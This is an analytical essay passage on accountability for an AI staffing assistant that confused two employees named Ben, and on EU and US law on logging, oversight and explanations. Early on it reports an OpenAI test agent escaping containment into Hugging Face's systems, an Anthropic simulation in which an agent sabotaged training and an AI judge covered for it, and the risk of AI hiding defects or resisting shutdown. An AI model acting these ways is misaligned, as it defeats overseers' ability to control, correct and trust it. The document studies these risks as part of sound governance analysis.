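The assistant itself is not among the parties who can answer to Ben. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that this makes delegating to an AI system different in kind from delegating to a person. A human operator knows before she decides that misusing her authority could end her career, and that knowledge affects her decision. An AI system has no career or reputation to protect. Its engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but DeBardeleben regards this as repair rather than deterrence. He calls this difference *accountability asymmetry*.

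DeBardeleben's argument does not require people to be more reliable than machines, and he does not want to blame the machines. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben still objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them and relied on containment that failed.

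The claim about personal stakes is plausible, but DeBardeleben supports it by argument and offers no measurements. Hidden data exposes a weakness in it, because a penalty deters people only if somebody can discover the mistake. Suppose a human adviser read sealed files for Alice, 2 per cent of the files she used concerned the wrong person, and one such mix-up in twenty came to light, at a cost to the adviser of £5,000. By skipping the identity check, she would risk an average of

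0.02 × 0.05 × £5,000 = £5

per file. If a check took ten minutes and her time was worth £36 an hour, it would cost her £6. An adviser who cared only about her own interests would not check. If a reviewer with access to the files caught half the mix-ups, the average risk would rise to £50 and checking would clearly pay. Most people have better motives than this, but those motives don't depend on penalties.

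The reports from Minab support the same conclusion. The commanders had careers to lose and reportedly bypassed the warnings anyway. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure of accountability is often weak, so one failure does not refute him, but it suggests that personal stakes alone cannot do much to prevent such failures. They can also give people a reason to hide mistakes. He warns that a machine with a strong interest in its own survival might likewise conceal its defects or resist shutdown.

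In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) gives another explanation of why delegation works. Legislatures hand power to central banks and courts because they can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. Alice's company can take back the assistant's access at any time, regardless of what the assistant has to lose. Monitoring and assessing the assistant are harder, because somebody has to read the files it read. The same would be true of a human adviser with exclusive access to the files.

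DeBardeleben proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to review it, and that the reviewer should have a different task or independent information. This remedy does not rely on stakes either. A second model is not enough by itself. He cites a simulation by Anthropic in which one agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. At Alice's company, a second model that received the same complaint and the same name could easily repeat the mix-up. A reviewer who also had the staff directory would see that there were two Bens.

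## What the law requires of those who deploy such systems

Several people can share moral responsibility for what happened to Ben, but a court can hold someone liable only if they owed a legal duty at the time. Suppose Alice's company is in the EU and Ben asks it for an explanation in December 2026. The rules that best fit his case are in the EU AI Act, but most of them do not apply yet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) have made it more useful to him.

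### The postponed duties

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, credit and public benefits, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The duties for the Annex III group were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the articles on logging, human oversight and deployers now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards.

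A system that a provider puts on the market before the new date is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a benefits agency could not rely on the exemption indefinitely. Alice's company might be able to, but the software firm will probably replace the assistant's underlying language model before long, and a regulator could treat that as a significant change.

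Alice's assistant is probably high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists the allocation of tasks based on a worker's behaviour or traits among the covered uses, and the assistant advised against Ben because of a complaint about somebody's behaviour. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final choice, as Alice did.

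Addleshaw Goddard explains that a provider can claim an exemption for some minor uses, such as a narrow procedural task. But ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that this exemption never covers an Annex III system that profiles people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's performance or conduct at work, which is roughly what Alice asked for.

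Intelligence agencies are largely outside these rules, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What the company must log and disclose

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after the sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

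The article does not list what a staffing assistant's log must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The company's log entry, which records only "20 results", would probably fail the general test because it would hardly help anyone identify a mix-up. Whether the law requires file versions and hashes is more debatable.

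The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Alice's company would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
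- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it
- tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system at work
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

The company controls its own files, and another man's complaint is not relevant to whether Ben should visit a client. But the duty on input data concerns the system's general purpose, so a single wrong file might not breach it. Under the two duties to inform people, Ben would learn that the assistant plays a part in staffing, but not that a complaint exists.

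Six months may be too short for Ben, who might not learn about the lost assignment until his annual review. A company that reviews its staff once a year therefore has good reason to keep the log longer.

### Whether Alice could be a lawful overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Alice could do some of them without the complaint file.

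| What an overseer must be able to do | Alice's position |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | She can learn that it sometimes confuses names, but cannot see when it has done so |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | She can, with training |
| Interpret its output correctly | She cannot: she takes its refusal to explain as a sign that the files contain something about Ben |
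| Disregard or override its output | She can |
| Stop it safely | She can |

The company could argue that Article 14 does not require an overseer to read every input. Doing so would often be impossible, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" leave room for confidentiality. It could also point to tests showing that the assistant rarely confuses people.

But the article also requires effective oversight, with the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Alice cannot reduce a risk if the only evidence of it is in the sealed file.

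On the better reading, Alice cannot satisfy Article 14 alone when the advice rests on a sealed file, but the company can satisfy it by dividing the work. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so Alice could judge the advice against what she knows of Ben, and the head of personnel could check any sealed record behind it. If the software cannot refer a case to a second person, the provider may have breached Article 14. If the software allows referrals but the company names only Alice as overseer, it has probably failed to give her enough authority and support under Article 26. No court has had to decide the question, because neither duty applies yet.

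This reading is harder to apply to data that nobody can open. The deployer of a sealed environment would have to rely on tests, attestations and error rates. A court might find those enough for a low-stakes task, but it is hard to see how anyone could detect a mistake about one person.

Article 14 requires a second check only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. The Act has no such rule for systems that match people by name, although Ben's case shows that a name can be just as misleading.

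### When advice counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

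Alice's company would say that Article 22 does not apply because she chose Carla. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument in a case that the CJEU decided in December 2023 (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it was calculated, but kept the weighting secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

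The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). Otherwise the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender, which is in the same position as Alice, could not have given one because it generally would not have the information.

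The judgment concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The assistant and Alice belong to the same company, but the court's reasoning still seems to apply. Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a human reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Alice had the authority but could not see the data in the sealed file. By sealing it, the company weakened its own argument that a human had made the decision.

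The company's best reply would be evidence that Alice uses the advice as one consideration among several. If the log shows that she rejects a third of the assistant's recommendations because of what she knows about her consultants, she probably doesn't draw strongly on them. That will be harder for the company to argue if she has accepted all of the last 200.

Ben would also have to show that the decision affected him significantly. Losing one assignment may not be enough, unless he also lost a bonus or a promotion as a result. If he succeeds, the company needs one of the exceptions, and none fits well. Employees can seldom refuse consent freely, and a company that used to choose its consultants without an assistant will struggle to show that it needs an automated decision.

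### Showing the secret to a court

When Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what this means. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company refused to tell her more about the assessment, citing trade secrets.

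CK won in an Austrian court, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, found that the company had already told her enough. There were strong signs that the company had given her wrong information, because the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The next court appointed an expert, who thought she needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a whole year, which would have included other people's data.

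The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the refusal rested on a different assessment from the one she had received, the company also had to explain the difference.

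The word "actually" rules out plausible reasons made up by a language model. If the company reran Alice's request without the complaint and the assistant then usually recommended Ben, the company could tell him that one restricted record had changed the advice.

The CJEU also ruled that when a company says it must protect information because it is a trade secret or contains other people's data, the company has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law, as a rule, denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law precludes such a rule because a country cannot fix the result of this balancing in advance.

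This procedure suits asymmetric access well because it lets an independent reader bound by confidentiality see the secret, much as a judge reads secret evidence. Like any inspector, this reader would need to know that there are two Bens, so the authority should also request both men's staff numbers.

#### A second right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. A human may be involved, so the article can apply whether or not Alice really made the decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the affected person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law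 can make exceptions to this right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

AlgoSoc published an argument that these conditions, and the equivalent right in the GDPR, may limit Article 86's practical effect. The article could still matter a great deal for Ben, because a court may well find that Alice's involvement takes his case outside Article 22 of the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not itself create a right to a new decision.

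It is also doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the new date. Read literally, these provisions give Ben no usable right under Article 86 in December 2026. A court might still enforce the article on the ground that lawmakers chose not to delay it.

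### Claims for compensation

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to sue the maker of a defective product and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

Suppose a hospital's software confuses two patients with the same name and recommends the wrong dose. The nurse who gives the drug isn't allowed to open the other patient's record, and the first patient is injured. Under the new directive, a claim against the software's maker could go as follows:

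1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the dose she received and a doctor's opinion.
2. The court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect confidential information and trade secrets.
3. If the maker fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective. It also does so if the software breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
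4. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's preamble gives the lack of a legally required logging function as an example of a breached safety requirement. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a maker that leaves out logging may therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

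The disclosure rule is weaker when the maker cannot see how customers use its software, because the maker has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. The hospital holds the two patients' records and probably the access log, but the patient is suing the maker. She may need a separate procedure under national law to get the hospital's records.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. It would also have made it easier for claimants who alleged fault to prove causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Claims against deployers now depend mainly on national law and the GDPR.

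Neither presumption would help Ben, because the Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person does not use for work, but not a lost assignment. Article 82 of the GDPR is more promising, because it provides compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. He would have to prove the breach, his loss and the connection between them, and he might never have won the client's approval anyway.

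### Health records and credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of these EU rules, but some industries have duties that apply to hidden data. The audit controls standard in the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals and health insurers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. This covers an AI system that reads patients' records, whether or not the doctor who uses it is allowed to open them.

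The standard does not specify the fields in a log entry. Another part of the rule requires a unique name or number for each user, but an AI system's service account can have its own. A hospital could therefore record every file the account reads without recording which doctor's question led to it. The log also does not belong to the patient. Patients can request a list of certain disclosures of their records, but the list leaves out those made for treatment, payment and the hospital's ordinary operations. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter and more detailed Security Rule in January 2025, so hospitals need to check whether later amendments add to these requirements.

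Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

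Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of a bankruptcy filed by someone with the same name. The loan officer may have no access to the record, but the lender must still be able to identify bankruptcy as the reason. The applicant can then reply that she has never been bankrupt. If the information came from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. She can get a free copy of the report and dispute the error.

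The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons does not depend on them, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. If a lender's assistant could say only that it cannot give its reason, as Alice's did, the lender would have no lawful explanation to send.

### What Ben could demand

Ben's strongest claim in December 2026 is the ordinary right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which applies regardless of who made the decision or how much it affected him. He can ask the company for his personal data, including data the company generated itself. The assistant's stored advice about him counts as personal data, so he should be able to see that it advised against him.

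The complaint is harder to classify. It describes another man, but the CJEU held in *Nowak* (2017) that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The assistant used the complaint to assess Ben, and he lost the assignment as a result. He could argue that this use made the complaint part of his data, and that the company cannot simply answer that it holds no complaint about him. The company would reply that this argument would give him a claim to his namesake's file. A sensible compromise is to treat the assistant's mistaken link between Ben and the complaint as his data, and the contents of the complaint as his namesake's.

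| What Ben wants | Whom he asks | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant's stored advice about him | The company | Available under GDPR Article 15 |
| An explanation of how it reached that advice | The company | Available under Article 15(1)(h) if Alice's approval does not prevent Article 22 from applying |
| A fresh human decision | The company | Available under Article 22 on the same condition, if the contract or consent exception applies |
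| An independent reading of the complaint file | The data protection authority or a court | The authority can obtain the file when it investigates his complaint |
| An explanation of the assistant's role in Alice's decision | The company | Doubtful under AI Act Article 86 until December 2027 |
| Compensation | The company | Possible under GDPR Article 82 if he proves a breach and a resulting loss |

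All these claims are made either against the company or to a public authority. Alice personally owes Ben nothing under these rules, and he has no data protection claim against the software firm unless it used his data for its own purposes. National law may give him more rights. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act allows countries to protect workers more generously.

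The company could probably withhold his namesake's identity, the name of the person who complained and the details of the allegation. It could also keep the assistant's full instructions and the software firm's code secret, as long as it explained in plain terms how the assistant produced the advice. It could not withhold everything just because the file is sealed. The CJEU repeated that protecting other people's rights should not result in "a refusal to provide all information".

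To answer Ben lawfully, the company might tell him that the assistant had advised against him because of a restricted record from another office, and that the company had since found the record was about someone else. He could then ask for a correction and a new decision. He might still guess whose record it was, so the company could leave out any mention of the office once it had admitted the mistake.

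If the company denied the mistake, Ben could complain to the data protection authority without knowing what was in the file. The GDPR lets the authority obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work, and its staff must keep what they learn confidential. An official could compare the staff number in the file's complaint with Ben's, or find out which office the man it describes worked in, and tell Ben that the record was not about him.
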